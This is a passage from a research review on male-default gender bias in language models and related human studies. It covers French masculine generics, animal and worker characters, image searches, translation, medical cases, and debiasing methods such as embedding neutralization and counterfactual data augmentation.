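Doyen and Todirascu measured how often six models used such masculine generics when they answered everyday questions in French. They built a database of 16,652 nouns for people and filtered out questions and answers about particular individuals. On average, 27.57 percent of answers contained a masculine generic when the question did not, compared with 78.55 percent when the question did.

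Many questions in the first group have nothing to do with people, so the answers need no nouns for them. Among the answers in that group that did mention people, about 69 to 76 percent contained a masculine generic, close to the 78.55 percent in the second group. The large difference between the groups therefore does not mean that users cause most of the masculine generics.

The wording of the question still seems to affect which nouns the models use. Masculine generics made up 79 percent of their nouns for people when the question contained a masculine generic, and about 56 percent when it didn't. Some of this difference probably comes from answers that repeat the user's words.

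French speakers also mostly use masculine generics, which made up 61 and 65 percent of the nouns for people in two collections of human-written answers. That is slightly more than in the models' answers to similar questions. Forms that include both genders, such as *vendeur(euse)* for "seller", made up less than 1 percent of the models' nouns for people, and neutral words such as *personne* made up 15 to 18 percent.

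These results show that the models follow a French convention, not that they assume the people described are men. The convention can still affect readers. Doyen and Todirascu cite an experiment in which French and German speakers tended to read masculine plurals as referring to men, even for stereotypically female jobs, while English speakers followed each job's stereotype.

Chen and colleagues also tested two of the six models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models invented mostly female characters in that English-language test, but still used masculine generics when writing in French.

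### Why animals lean male and workers lean female

Researchers have mostly attributed the contrast to uneven post-training. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have corrected stereotypes about doctors and flight attendants, but not about bears. Chen and colleagues also suspect post-training. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training, and found that 82 percent of GPT-2 XL's characters were men. But the two models also differ in size and training text. The OLMo 3 results are better evidence that post-training increases the number of female workers, although the OLMo 3 base model already produced many.

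For animals, Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers use neutral wording to avoid bias. Walsh told UW News that this is a hypothesis, because outsiders can "only poke at" these largely proprietary models. It fits poorly with the team's expectation that developers had paid no attention to animals, although a habit of neutral wording learned from examples about people could have spread to animals. English speakers also often call an animal "it" for reasons unrelated to fairness. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training made the models describe animals as male more often, neutrally more often, or neither. Running the animal prompts on the public stages of OLMo 3 would answer this for one model.

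The contrast between animals and workers may already exist in the training text. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that gender bias in children's books is stronger for animals than for human characters. Over the twentieth century, female human characters became more common in these books, but female animals did not. Readers of *The Pudding* also preferred masculine animals by three to one. In profiles of workers, models exaggerate whichever gender is more likely. If they do the same with animals, they could turn this preference into the ratio of nearly twenty to one in their stories. The same tendency could turn a mild preference for female workers into a large one. This would explain both results even if developers didn't treat animals and workers differently, but nobody has tested it.

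Occupations also give a model information about gender that "rabbit" does not. This explains why models write secretaries as women more often than they do carpenters, but not why they make most chefs women when most real chefs are men.

The prompts are another possible explanation, because the studies did not ask for the same thing.

| Test | What the prompt asks for | Lean when a gender is given |
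|---|---|---|
| Animal stories | The rest of an unfinished line | Male |
| Unfinished sentences about workers | A male or female pronoun | Male |
| Complete sentences about workers | The likelier of two sentences | Female |
| Pictures of workers | A guess at the gender | Male |
| Story openings about workers | A main character's full name | Female |
| OLMo 3 narratives | Missing details, such as name and gender | Female |

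In both tests in the table that ask the model to invent a worker, the models leaned female. Models that only had to continue a sentence leaned male for workers as well as animals. Some of the apparent difference between animals and workers may therefore come from whether the model was continuing a sentence or inventing a character. This does not explain the test in which models chose between complete sentences, because they leaned female there without inventing anyone.

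The studies also use different baselines. Finkley and colleagues compared the animals' genders with a survey of readers, while the studies of workers mostly used labour statistics. The choice of baseline affects how large the biases seem, but not their direction. Compared with an even split, the gendered animals are still mostly male, and the workers in Chen and colleagues' stories are still mostly female. Without a survey in which people write about workers, it is unclear whether human writers would also choose women more often than labour statistics predict.

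Swapping the prompts could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the same models to continue a line in which a baker says, "I must go to the river", and to write the opening of a story about a bear, including the bear's full name. If the baker became male and the bear female, the form of the prompt would explain most of the contrast. If neither gender changed, the contrast would have to come from how models treat people and animals.

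## How a male default could harm people

A male default is more worrying in decisions made for "people" in general, such as a drug dose or a safety standard, than in a chatbot that makes every bear male, which does little obvious damage. In the chain Bailey and colleagues describe, web text links the concept of a person with men, children learn the link from the language around them, and AI systems learn it from their training text. In their account, both then favour men in decisions about health, safety and work. The bias could outlast the people who hold it, because AI systems would still learn from what earlier generations wrote.

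Researchers have tested only some of these links. The association in text is well established, and base models learn gender associations from text, although post-training can reverse their overall direction. The link to children is inferred from research showing that children notice statistical patterns in language, but no experiment has traced a child's idea of a person back to those patterns. The closest evidence for the last link, from a male default to worse decisions for women, comes from experiments on adults who look at biased pictures.

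### Searching for pictures of "a person"

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), began with Google image searches. A research assistant searched for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, through a connection in that country, and counted the men and women in the first 100 images. Three months later a second assistant did the same in 52 countries. Men made up about 90 percent of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30 percent in Belgium.

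Countries with more gender inequality on a World Economic Forum index had more men in their results. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Unequal countries also differ from equal ones in wealth and in what their websites publish, so the correlation does not show that inequality caused the difference. The results also change over time, as the two sets of figures correlated at 0.60 among countries in both rounds.

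Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such results influence the people who see them. They showed 130 Americans mock search results for four little-known jobs: chandler (a candle maker), draper (a cloth seller), peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Men made up 90 percent of the workers pictured for some jobs, as in the Hungarian results for "person", and half for the others. Before seeing the results, participants mostly expected a man in all four jobs. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more likely worker 31 percent of the time for jobs pictured with mostly men and 58 percent of the time for jobs pictured with equal numbers of men and women.

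Participants also saw photographs of a man and a woman and chose one to hire. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39 percent of the time after seeing the mostly male pictures and 64 percent after seeing the balanced ones. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, pictures in which 70 percent of the workers were women moved answers towards women.

These effects are large for a single look at a screen. Some participants may have guessed what the experimenters expected, because they answered the same questions before and after seeing the pictures. The hiring decision was also hypothetical, and participants saw only a photograph of each applicant. More importantly, although Vlasceanu and Amodio took the proportions from searches for "person", the pictures showed perukers, so participants learned who does an unfamiliar job. The experiment therefore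 does not show that a male default for "person" affects anyone's decisions.

### Learning from generated pictures and text

Later experiments have used material from AI systems, again mostly about jobs. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85 percent of these pictures. Participants chose a White man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 percent afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

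The six-point shift is much smaller than the effect for perukers, perhaps because people already have an idea of who manages money. It is close to an earlier result that *Representativeness and face-ism* cites, in which image searches shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 percent. Nobody tested how long the six-point shift lasts.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how a machine could amplify a human bias and pass it back to people. People who judged groups of faces were slightly biased toward calling them sad. A neural network trained on their answers called 65 percent of new groups sad, although only half were. People who then worked with the network became more biased, while people who worked with other people did not. Language models that give nearly every worker in an occupation the same gender exaggerate in a similar way, so a similar loop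 is plausible for gender bias.

A loop for "person" in particular would require image generators to depict "a person" as male. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found this in Stable Diffusion, whose images for "person" were most similar to its images for "man" and least similar to those for a person of nonbinary gender. But results vary among more recent generators, and one produces almost only women.

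The 2022 finding is about text, and there is less evidence that text influences people than that pictures do. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans searched Google for either pictures or news text about occupations, then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things. Ratings were 0.06 further from neutral after pictures than in the control group, but only 0.001 further after text. One reason is that a sentence like "The doctor administered the test" can leave out gender, while a photograph of a doctor usually cannot. The experiment could rule out only text effects of 0.11 or more, so a small effect remains possible.

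Text has more influence when it is deliberately one-sided. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 participants chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice around three traits the researchers supplied. Stereotypical advice made participants' choices more stereotypical, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their usual bias. But participants could see whether each stranger was a man or a woman, so the experiments did not test whether text can change the gender people assume by default.

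### The doctor who becomes a man in Spanish

A translation program can do harm by giving the reader false information, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Bailey and colleagues give the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure." Spanish requires either the masculine *el doctor* or the feminine *la doctora*. The word "her" indicates that the doctor is a woman, but the program wrote *el doctor*. It also translated "her" as *le*, which can mean either "him" or "her", so a Spanish reader can't notice the mistake.

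The program made the nurse female (*la enfermera*), although the English sentence doesn't give the nurse's gender. If it had treated everybody as male, it would have written *el enfermero*. The example is therefore at least as much about job stereotypes as about a male default.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) report in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* that ChatGPT still made mistakes of this kind in September 2025. In two examples translated into Italian, it made a housekeeper female although the sentence referred to him as "he", and a farmer male although the sentence referred to her as "she". To measure how often models make such mistakes, they tested three smaller models on thousands of similar sentences. Llama 2 is a base model, TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training to follow instructions. The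 table gives the percentage of sentences in which each model gave the worker the correct gender.

| | "He", stereotypically male job | "He", stereotypically female job | "She", stereotypically male job | "She", stereotypically female job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90.2 | 70.2 | 9.9 | 39.5 |
| TowerBase | 88.5 | 64.7 | 8.4 | 41.9 |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5 | 58.4 | 40.9 | 65.4 |

The example of the doctor called "her" belongs in the third column, where TowerInstruct was right 41 percent of the time and the other two models were right less than 10 percent of the time.

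The four columns also let us separate the male default from the stereotypes. Averaged over both kinds of job, TowerBase was right for 76.6 percent of the men and 25.2 percent of the women, a gap of 51 points. For TowerInstruct the gap was only 19 points. Both models were also right more often for workers who fit the stereotype, but that gap hardly changed, from 29 points to 26. Learning to follow instructions reduced the male default far more than the stereotypes. The stories about workers followed a similar pattern. They included many more women, but the order of occupations stayed much the same.

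A model that always writes the masculine form gets the gender right for every "he" without using the pronoun at all. So Manna and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. TowerBase did this for 12 percent of pairs and TowerInstruct for 37 percent. All three models are small and several years behind the current leaders, so these figures do not show how often a leading model would get the doctor's gender wrong in Spanish today.

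When the original gives no gender, a masculine translation may just follow the grammar of the target language. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that models systematically preferred masculine forms, and related this to masculine generics in languages such as Spanish and French. The effect was weaker in translations into Basque, which has no grammatical gender, and had no consistent direction when the original was in English. Masculine generics don't justify *el doctor* in the example, because the English sentence indicates that the doctor is a woman.

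### Research on men and invented male patients

Medicine is the hardest case to judge because three separate problems can harm the same woman. Researchers may have studied mostly men and applied the results to everybody. A model may default to male when a patient's sex isn't stated. Or it may describe a patient's needs as less serious than a man's when it is told she is a woman. Only the first two problems are androcentric in the strict sense. The third is a different bias, which doesn't require a male default and could come from a stereotype that women exaggerate.

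Language models can inherit gaps in medical research. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), which tested 22 models on women's health, refers to a "well-documented gender data gap" in the medical literature. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may therefore miss symptoms specific to women, and reports that models failed on about 60 percent of its questions. That failure rate is serious, but it is not evidence of a male standard without a comparison to equally difficult questions about men. Maurya and colleagues also point out that guidelines in women's health change often, which would also cause errors.

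There is more direct evidence that models assume patients are male. Teachers have begun to use models to write practice cases for medical students. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 such cases, covering 15 conditions of the heart and blood vessels. Compared with United States health statistics, GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the conditions. For example, 90 percent of its heart failure patients were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 conditions and women in the other four.

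This could be a stereotype about heart disease rather than a male default for patients in general. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two models for 250 patients each and avoided steering the models towards any particular group. Of the patients GPT-3.5 produced, 65 percent were men. The second model's version date suggests it was GPT-4o mini. Its patients were 93 percent men, but it used only nine different full names and called 186 of the 250 patients John, so the 93 percent mostly reflects one stock answer.

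*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that apparently the same version of GPT-4o mini leaned toward "female" instead. The researchers wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnosis, removed every mention of it, and had four models guess the sex. GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70 percent of the time, DeepSeek 61 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36 percent. When the models could abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others did in 58 to 84 percent of cases.

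The guesses depended heavily on the medical specialty. All four models guessed that every cardiology and urology patient was male and every psychiatry and rheumatology patient was female. Most of these results come from one or two cases that the models answered ten times, because there were only 50 cases for 44 specialties. The pattern looks more like a set of stereotypes about diseases than a single default. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, one model's descriptions of adult patients went from 1.5 men for every woman to 1.8 women for every man when the researchers added context to the prompt.

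Students who learn from practice cases mostly about men could come to expect heart disease in men, much as people who saw the pictures came to expect perukers to be male. Krieger and colleagues raise this concern but did not test any students.

### Women's needs and the limits of swapping gender

Researchers can test whether a model plays down women's needs by changing only the patient's gender in a record. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with 617 records of older people receiving care in London and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for the men and 14,391 for the women. One pair of summaries described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as independent "despite her limitations". Llama 3 showed no significant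 differences. Both models date from 2024, and Rickman did not measure whether the summaries changed how much care anyone would receive.

Krieger and colleagues swapped the gender in 50 real hospital notes and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times for each version. It ranked the correct diagnosis lower for the woman in eight cases and lower for the man in three. The largest difference was for a swollen abdominal artery, with an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. For coronary artery disease the average ranks were almost the same, at 3.06 for the woman and 3.03 for the man. In four of these 11 cases the model also ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman.

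Some of these differences may be reasonable. Men make up about 61 percent of heart attack patients in the statistics that Krieger and colleagues use, so a careful doctor with identical notes might also consider a heart attack slightly more likely in a man. A lower rank for women is therefore not necessarily a bias, though frequency does not justify every difference. Tsintsiper and colleagues also compared diagnoses for men and women, and found at least one different diagnosis in 58 to 78 percent of the pairs of lists. They do not report how much two lists for the same sex would differ by chance.

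Swapping gender has a more basic limitation: it cannot detect a male standard. Rickman uses a definition called counterfactual fairness, which in simplified form is

P(output | record, woman) = P(output | record, man)

Suppose researchers tested a drug only on men and settled on 10 milligrams, but women need 5. A model that recommends 10 milligrams to everybody satisfies the equation, because it gives the same output for both versions of every record, but it gives every woman twice the dose she needs. Detecting that harm requires comparing the model's advice for women with what is right for women, rather than with its advice for men. Similarly, if women with a condition often have different symptoms from men, changing "he" to "she" in a man's notes will not produce a realistic record of a female patient.

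### How large the harm could be

A sceptic can accept the 2022 finding and still doubt that it matters much. In a chain, each link weakens the effect of the one before it, unless something amplifies it along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that text affects a model's output, the output affects people's beliefs, and beliefs affect decisions, each with a strength of 0.3 on a standardised scale. If there is no other route from text to decisions, the total effect is

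0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Text one standard deviation more male-biased would then shift decisions by less than 3 percent of a standard deviation. Other causes, such as who sits on the deciding committee or which patients are easiest to recruit for a study, could matter far more.

There are two replies to this. Models sometimes amplify a bias instead of weakening it, as the network that judged faces did. And some decisions, such as setting a safety standard, affect very many people at once, so even a small chance that a male default influences one may be worth preventing. Neither reply shows how large the harm is. The hiring choices were hypothetical, and none of the medical studies followed patients to see whether their treatment changed.

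The most direct test would be to have a model make decisions for people of unstated gender. For example, researchers could ask it how high to mount a shelf so that an average person can reach it comfortably, then ask the same about an average man and an average woman. If the height for a person matched the height for a man, the male default would have affected the decision. Researchers could then use data on women's reach to find how many women could not reach the shelf comfortably.

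## What a fair default would be, and how to get one

The shelf question could show that a model treats the average man as the average person, but correcting this requires deciding what the model should do instead. A model that has to refer to someone of unstated gender could follow one of four standards. It could avoid gender, with words such as "they" or "the nurse". It could choose a gender at random, with equal odds. It could match the population, so that the nurses it describes are women as often as real nurses are. Or it could ask the user, or follow hints in the user's wording.

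### Four standards and three cases

| | A bear in a children's story | A nurse in a short biography | A patient in a medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid gender | "It" or "the bear" | "They" or "the nurse" | "The patient" |
| Equal share | Half the bears are female | Half the nurses are women | Half the patients are women, whatever the disease |
| Match the population | Unclear which population counts | Most nurses are women | Depends on the disease |
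| Ask or follow the user | The parent or child chooses | The user may not know | The user gives the sex if it matters |

An invented bear has no real gender to get wrong, so a default should be judged by the pattern it produces across many stories, and an equal share of male and female animals produces the fairest one. Suppose a child hears ten stories in which the animal has a gender. If 95 percent of such animals are male, as in the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, the chance that all ten are male is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With an equal share, it is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A model that matched the animals in existing children's books would copy their bias. Following users' preferences has a similar weakness, because the readers of *The Pudding* preferred male animals too.

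If the nurse is a real person, a guessed pronoun can be wrong. Suppose that 90 percent of nurses are women. A model that chooses "she" 90 percent of the time and "he" 10 percent of the time will be wrong in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of cases. Always writing "she" would be wrong in 10 percent, and using each pronoun equally often would be wrong in 50 percent. Neutral wording avoids the error because it makes no claim about gender. Asking the user works only if the user knows the answer, and the nurse has the best right to decide.

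Inventing equal numbers of male and female nurses would weaken the stereotype that nurses are women, which matching the real population would preserve. But equal numbers in every occupation would misrepresent who does the work. Chen and colleagues think that models that make most of their invented workers women could also create new stereotypes about women dominating certain jobs.

Their study also illustrates how hard it is to check whether a model matches the population. One of their measures takes men's share of the model's characters in each occupation, subtracts men's real share, and averages the differences. Suppose two occupations each have equal numbers of women and men, and a model makes everyone in one male and everyone in the other female. The differences are +0.5 and −0.5, so the average is 0, a perfect score, although the model is as stereotyped as it could be. Averaging the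 absolute differences would give 0.5 and reveal the problem.

The right answer to a medical question can depend on the patient's sex. Neutral wording is risky because it can hide a male standard, such as a dose tested only on men. When the answer for a real patient depends on sex, a model should ask what the patient's sex is. Practice cases for students have two legitimate aims that conflict. Matching the patient population teaches students how common a disease is in each sex, while including equal numbers of men and women gives them more experience with the sex that has it less often.

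All four standards can leave out nonbinary people. An equal split between women and men excludes them, while giving each group a third would make them far more common than they are. If a model matched a population in which 1 percent of people were nonbinary, a student who read 50 cases would have a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of encountering no nonbinary people. "They" includes nonbinary people, but readers cannot tell a nonbinary nurse from a nurse whose gender the writer left out. Seaborn and colleagues criticise the usual methods of removing bias, including swapping genders and avoiding them, for assuming that there are only two genders.

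The three cases therefore call for different defaults. A model should choose the genders of invented characters at random, preferably making some of them nonbinary. It should use gender-neutral wording for real people until somebody supplies their pronouns. When it gives medical advice, it should state which sex the advice applies to, or ask the patient's sex.

### Does neutral wording erase women?

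Finkley, Li and Walsh object to neutrality as the general default. Their argument, which they summarise as "neutrality bites", has five steps:

1. Models often avoid giving an animal a gender.
2. When they do give it one, it is nearly always male.
3. Readers therefore meet many male and neutral animals but hardly any female ones.
4. It matters whether readers meet female characters.
5. Neutral wording contributes to the shortage of female characters, so developers should spread genders more equally instead of relying on it.

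The data from Finkley and colleagues support the first three steps, at least for the lines they used. For the fourth, they draw on Tarleton Gillespie, who argues that media visibility helps affirm that a group belongs in society. This is plausible, but they leave the effect on readers to future research.

The fifth step is the most disputable. The share of stories with a female animal is the product of two numbers:

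female share = share of animals with a gender × share of those that are female

In the stories set at a river, the models gave 34.4 percent of animals a gender, and 8.1 percent of those were female, so 2.8 percent of all the animals were female. The human readers gave 53.2 percent a gender, and 25.2 percent of those were female, or 13.4 percent of all the animals. If the models had gendered the same share of animals as the readers but kept their own ratio of females to males, 4.3 percent of all the animals would have been female. If they had kept their own share of gendered animals but used the readers' ratio, 8.7 percent would have been female. The male lean among gendered animals therefore accounts for more of the shortage of females than neutral wording does.

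Neutral wording also removes male characters. If the models had given every neutral animal a gender in the same ratio as the others, the share of female animals across all 23,800 stories would have risen from 2 to 5 percent, and the share of male animals from 41 to 95 percent. The most neutral model, OLMo 3, had the fewest male animals and the second-highest share of female ones. Mistral was the next most neutral and had almost no female animals, so there is no clear sign among these six models that more neutral wording means fewer female animals.

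The calculation assumes that neutral wording replaces males and females in proportion, which may be wrong. The models used neutral wording most often for cats and birds, the animals that people are most likely to imagine as female, so it could be replacing a disproportionate share of female characters. This probably does not explain the whole shortage of females, because even the human readers made only about a third of their gendered cats female.

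Readers may also picture a man when the wording is neutral. *What do they mean?* (Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison, 2024), a review of research on "they", describes an experiment in which people read about a job candidate and then chose who it was. They were more likely to choose a man after reading "the applicant" or "they", but not after "he or she" or the newer pronoun "ze". In other studies, children formed more inclusive images after "they". *Beyond She and He*, which proposes a framework for research on neutral pronouns, reports that naming both genders and using neutral wording each reduce the male bias that masculine forms cause. "They" is therefore better than "he", but it does not always remove the male default.

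Naming both genders has drawbacks too. Batista da Costa and colleagues report that "he" comes first in the pair in 97.5 percent of cases in twentieth-century texts. The phrase also leaves out nonbinary people and may narrow what readers imagine. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* describes an experiment in which participants who read "he/she" mostly picked photographs of conventional-looking men and women, while those who read the neutral Swedish pronoun *hen* showed no such preference.

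The argument about animals is also hard to extend to people. Only two of the 23,800 stories called a single animal "they". A writer can call a bear "it" but not a nurse, and "they" may be the accurate word for a nurse who is nonbinary or whose gender nobody has mentioned. Finkley and colleagues accept much of this. They welcome neutral language for people and want ambiguity to remain an option, as long as developers do not treat it as the best answer everywhere. Their evidence supports that position, but it does not establish that neutral wording makes female animals so rare.

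### Rules for writers and for models

Institutions that publish rules for human writers mostly favour neutral wording. Under one set of guidelines quoted by Batista da Costa and colleagues, authors should avoid both the generic "he" and "he or she", use "they" or rewrite the sentence, and use a known person's own pronouns. The United Nations advises writers to make gender visible only when it is relevant. The French Senate, by contrast, passed a bill against inclusive language on the grounds that the masculine already serves as a neutral form. A developer whose model writes in many languages cannot satisfy all these rules with one default.

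Inferring a developer's rules from what its models write is also risky. In the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a gender to far more animals than the older GPT-4o did. One would not expect this if OpenAI had consistently trained its models to be neutral about the gender of animal characters.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

A model has to be able to follow whichever standard its developer chooses. In an early attempt to remove gender bias, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, 2016) changed word embeddings trained on news articles. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The differences pointed in roughly similar directions, and the researchers used them to calculate a single gender direction, g.

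Their method then makes two changes. "Neutralize" removes the gender direction from every word that should be neutral:

new vector = w − (w · g) g

It then rescales the result to a length of 1. "Equalize" adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally similar to both.

In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, the first number is the word's position along the gender direction. "He" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "person" is (0.28, 0.96). "Person" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "he" and 0.60 with "she". Neutralizing "person" sets its first number to 0, and rescaling gives (0, 1). "Person" now has a similarity of 0.8 with each pronoun.

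The method would therefore remove most of the gap that Bailey and colleagues measured, because "person" would be equally similar to both words in every equalized pair. Since the method forces this equality, a score of zero would confirm that the arithmetic had worked, but it would be weak evidence that "person" no longer had a male meaning in other respects.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender bias can remain after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method removes the gender direction from word embeddings. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embeddings, leaving out words like "mother" that are female by definition. After the removal, a program sorted the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before. In another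 test, a program trained on the original lean of 1,000 words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent in the original embeddings.

This is possible because the method changes how words relate to "he" and "she" but leaves most of their relations to each other intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that sorts job applications could learn to treat such words alike without using a gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in a version of GloVe designed to keep gender separate during training. The second test was still 96.5 percent accurate on that version.

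Some of what the tests recovered is not bias. The most female words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male ones included "burly". Such words would fall into different groups even in a society without stereotypes. The tests also used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, whereas "person" leans only slightly male. A fairer test for "person" would compare its nearest neighbours before and after the change, counting how many in each set had originally leaned male. If the number stayed the same, the male default would still be present in a less obvious form.

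In current models, the successor to the gender direction is the steering vector, a list of numbers that a program adds to a model's internal calculations while it writes, to push the output towards or away from some concept. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) looks for a gender steering vector in several open chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B. *Dialz* (2025), which presents software for building such vectors, reports a test on 50 prompts designed to bring out gender stereotypes. Prompting alone lowered the average stereotype score from 6.5 to 4.5, and a steering vector did slightly better, lowering it to 4.3. The test measured stereotypes, so it does not show how steering would affect a male default.

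### Changing the text a model learns from

Developers can change a model's training text instead of correcting the model afterwards. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program adds a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, so a text containing "A person should keep his word" would also contain "A person should keep her word". If the program did this perfectly, "he" and "she" would occur equally often and in the same contexts. This would address both masculine generics and word frequency, the two explanations of the 2022 finding that are hardest to rule out.

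Real programs don't fully achieve this. *It's All in the Name* (2019) reports that swapping gendered words also leaves the indirect bias that Gonen and Goldberg described. It proposes swapping first names too, since otherwise "John lost his keys" becomes "John lost her keys". Swapping a patient's gender can also make medical text false, and the method covers only women and men.

Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, rewrote text to make it gender-neutral. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with a gendered beginning or ending. "Spokesman" occurred 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, and only about a fifth of the distinct nouns were feminine. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter", and used them to rewrite a small collection of text. They also used a program to replace "he" and "she" with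 "they". They then fine-tuned three models, training them a little further on the rewritten text.

The table shows the results after three passes through the fully rewritten text. In the first test, a score of 50 means the model does not prefer stereotyped sentences to their opposites. In the second, a negative score means a bias against women. The last column gives the percentage of continuations that were hurtful, for sentences about women and men.

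| Model | Stereotyped sentences preferred (%) | Bias on Reddit sentences | Hurtful continuations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 → 54.2 | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.0 → 12.4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7 → 51.9 | −1.83 → −2.71 | 7.9 → 9.3 |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 → 49.0 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 3.5 → 2.8 |

RoBERTa improved on all three measures. Phi-1.5, the newest of the models, improved on one and got worse on the other two. GPT-2's improvement in the first column amounts to seven of 262 sentence pairs, so it could be chance. Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that such measures often disagree and that other researchers have found flaws in the first one.

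Neutral rewriting also loses information. In one of their examples, "He told newsmen at the scene" becomes "They told reporters at the scene". "Reporters" is an improvement, but readers can no longer tell that the speaker was a particular man. The program also replaces every "she", so it removes women from the text as well as men. Finkley and colleagues' worry applies more directly here than to their own animal stories. A more selective program would replace only generic pronouns, but it would first have to identify them.

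### Teaching a model to follow instructions

Developers can also teach a model to write inclusively. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, did this for Polish, in which masculine forms are the default for mixed groups and often for women. They trained several models on human-written examples of inclusive proofreading and of translation between Polish and English. They also gave the models explicit rules for inclusive Polish in a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. They report that the models learned to write inclusively in both tasks.

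This method targets androcentrism in a model's output more directly than the others here. In both tasks, however, the model starts from a text someone else wrote, so it could learn to correct masculine forms in such texts and still make most of the people it invents men.

Giving the model an instruction takes the least work, and it lets a developer use different standards for different tasks. It works less well for an equal share, because a model that writes one story in each conversation has no others to balance it against. Instead, an ordinary program could pick the character's gender at random and add it to the prompt for the model to follow. The developer could then set the proportions, including the share of nonbinary characters.

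### Whether these methods change the concept of a person

Most of these experiments measured stereotypes or inclusive wording. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) came closest to testing the concept of a person. They gave models pairs of sentences such as "The athletes were waiting on the steps. It was obvious that some of the ..." and compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. They used 34 neutral nouns, each with a masculine and a feminine version ("sportsmen" and "sportswomen"), in 44 pairs of sentences.

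After neutral nouns, the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, gave "people" the highest probability, but "men" was about three times as likely as "women". Even after feminine nouns like "sportswomen", "people" was 21 percent less likely than "men". When the first sentence was about one person of unstated gender, "they" was 88 percent less likely than "he". Some of this may reflect how common each word is, as with RoBERTa's guesses for "person", but the model's predictions still show a male default.

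Bartl and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 model from the earlier experiment after its training on neutral text. It now preferred "they" for one person, even when the first sentence was about a "sportswoman". But after plural neutral nouns such as "athletes", its most likely word was "men", ahead of "people". The other English models, including the original GPT-2, generally favoured "people" there. The training had changed the model's pronouns without removing its male default, and may have strengthened that default. GPT-2 is small and old, and a larger model might learn a more general lesson from the same text.

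The results were worse in German, where Bartl and colleagues tested a single model. *Männer* ("men") was always more likely than *Frauen* ("women") or *Personen* ("persons"), even after feminine nouns. Inclusive forms such as *Akademiker\*innen* made *Frauen* and *Personen* more likely than the masculine form did, but *Männer* was still more likely than either.

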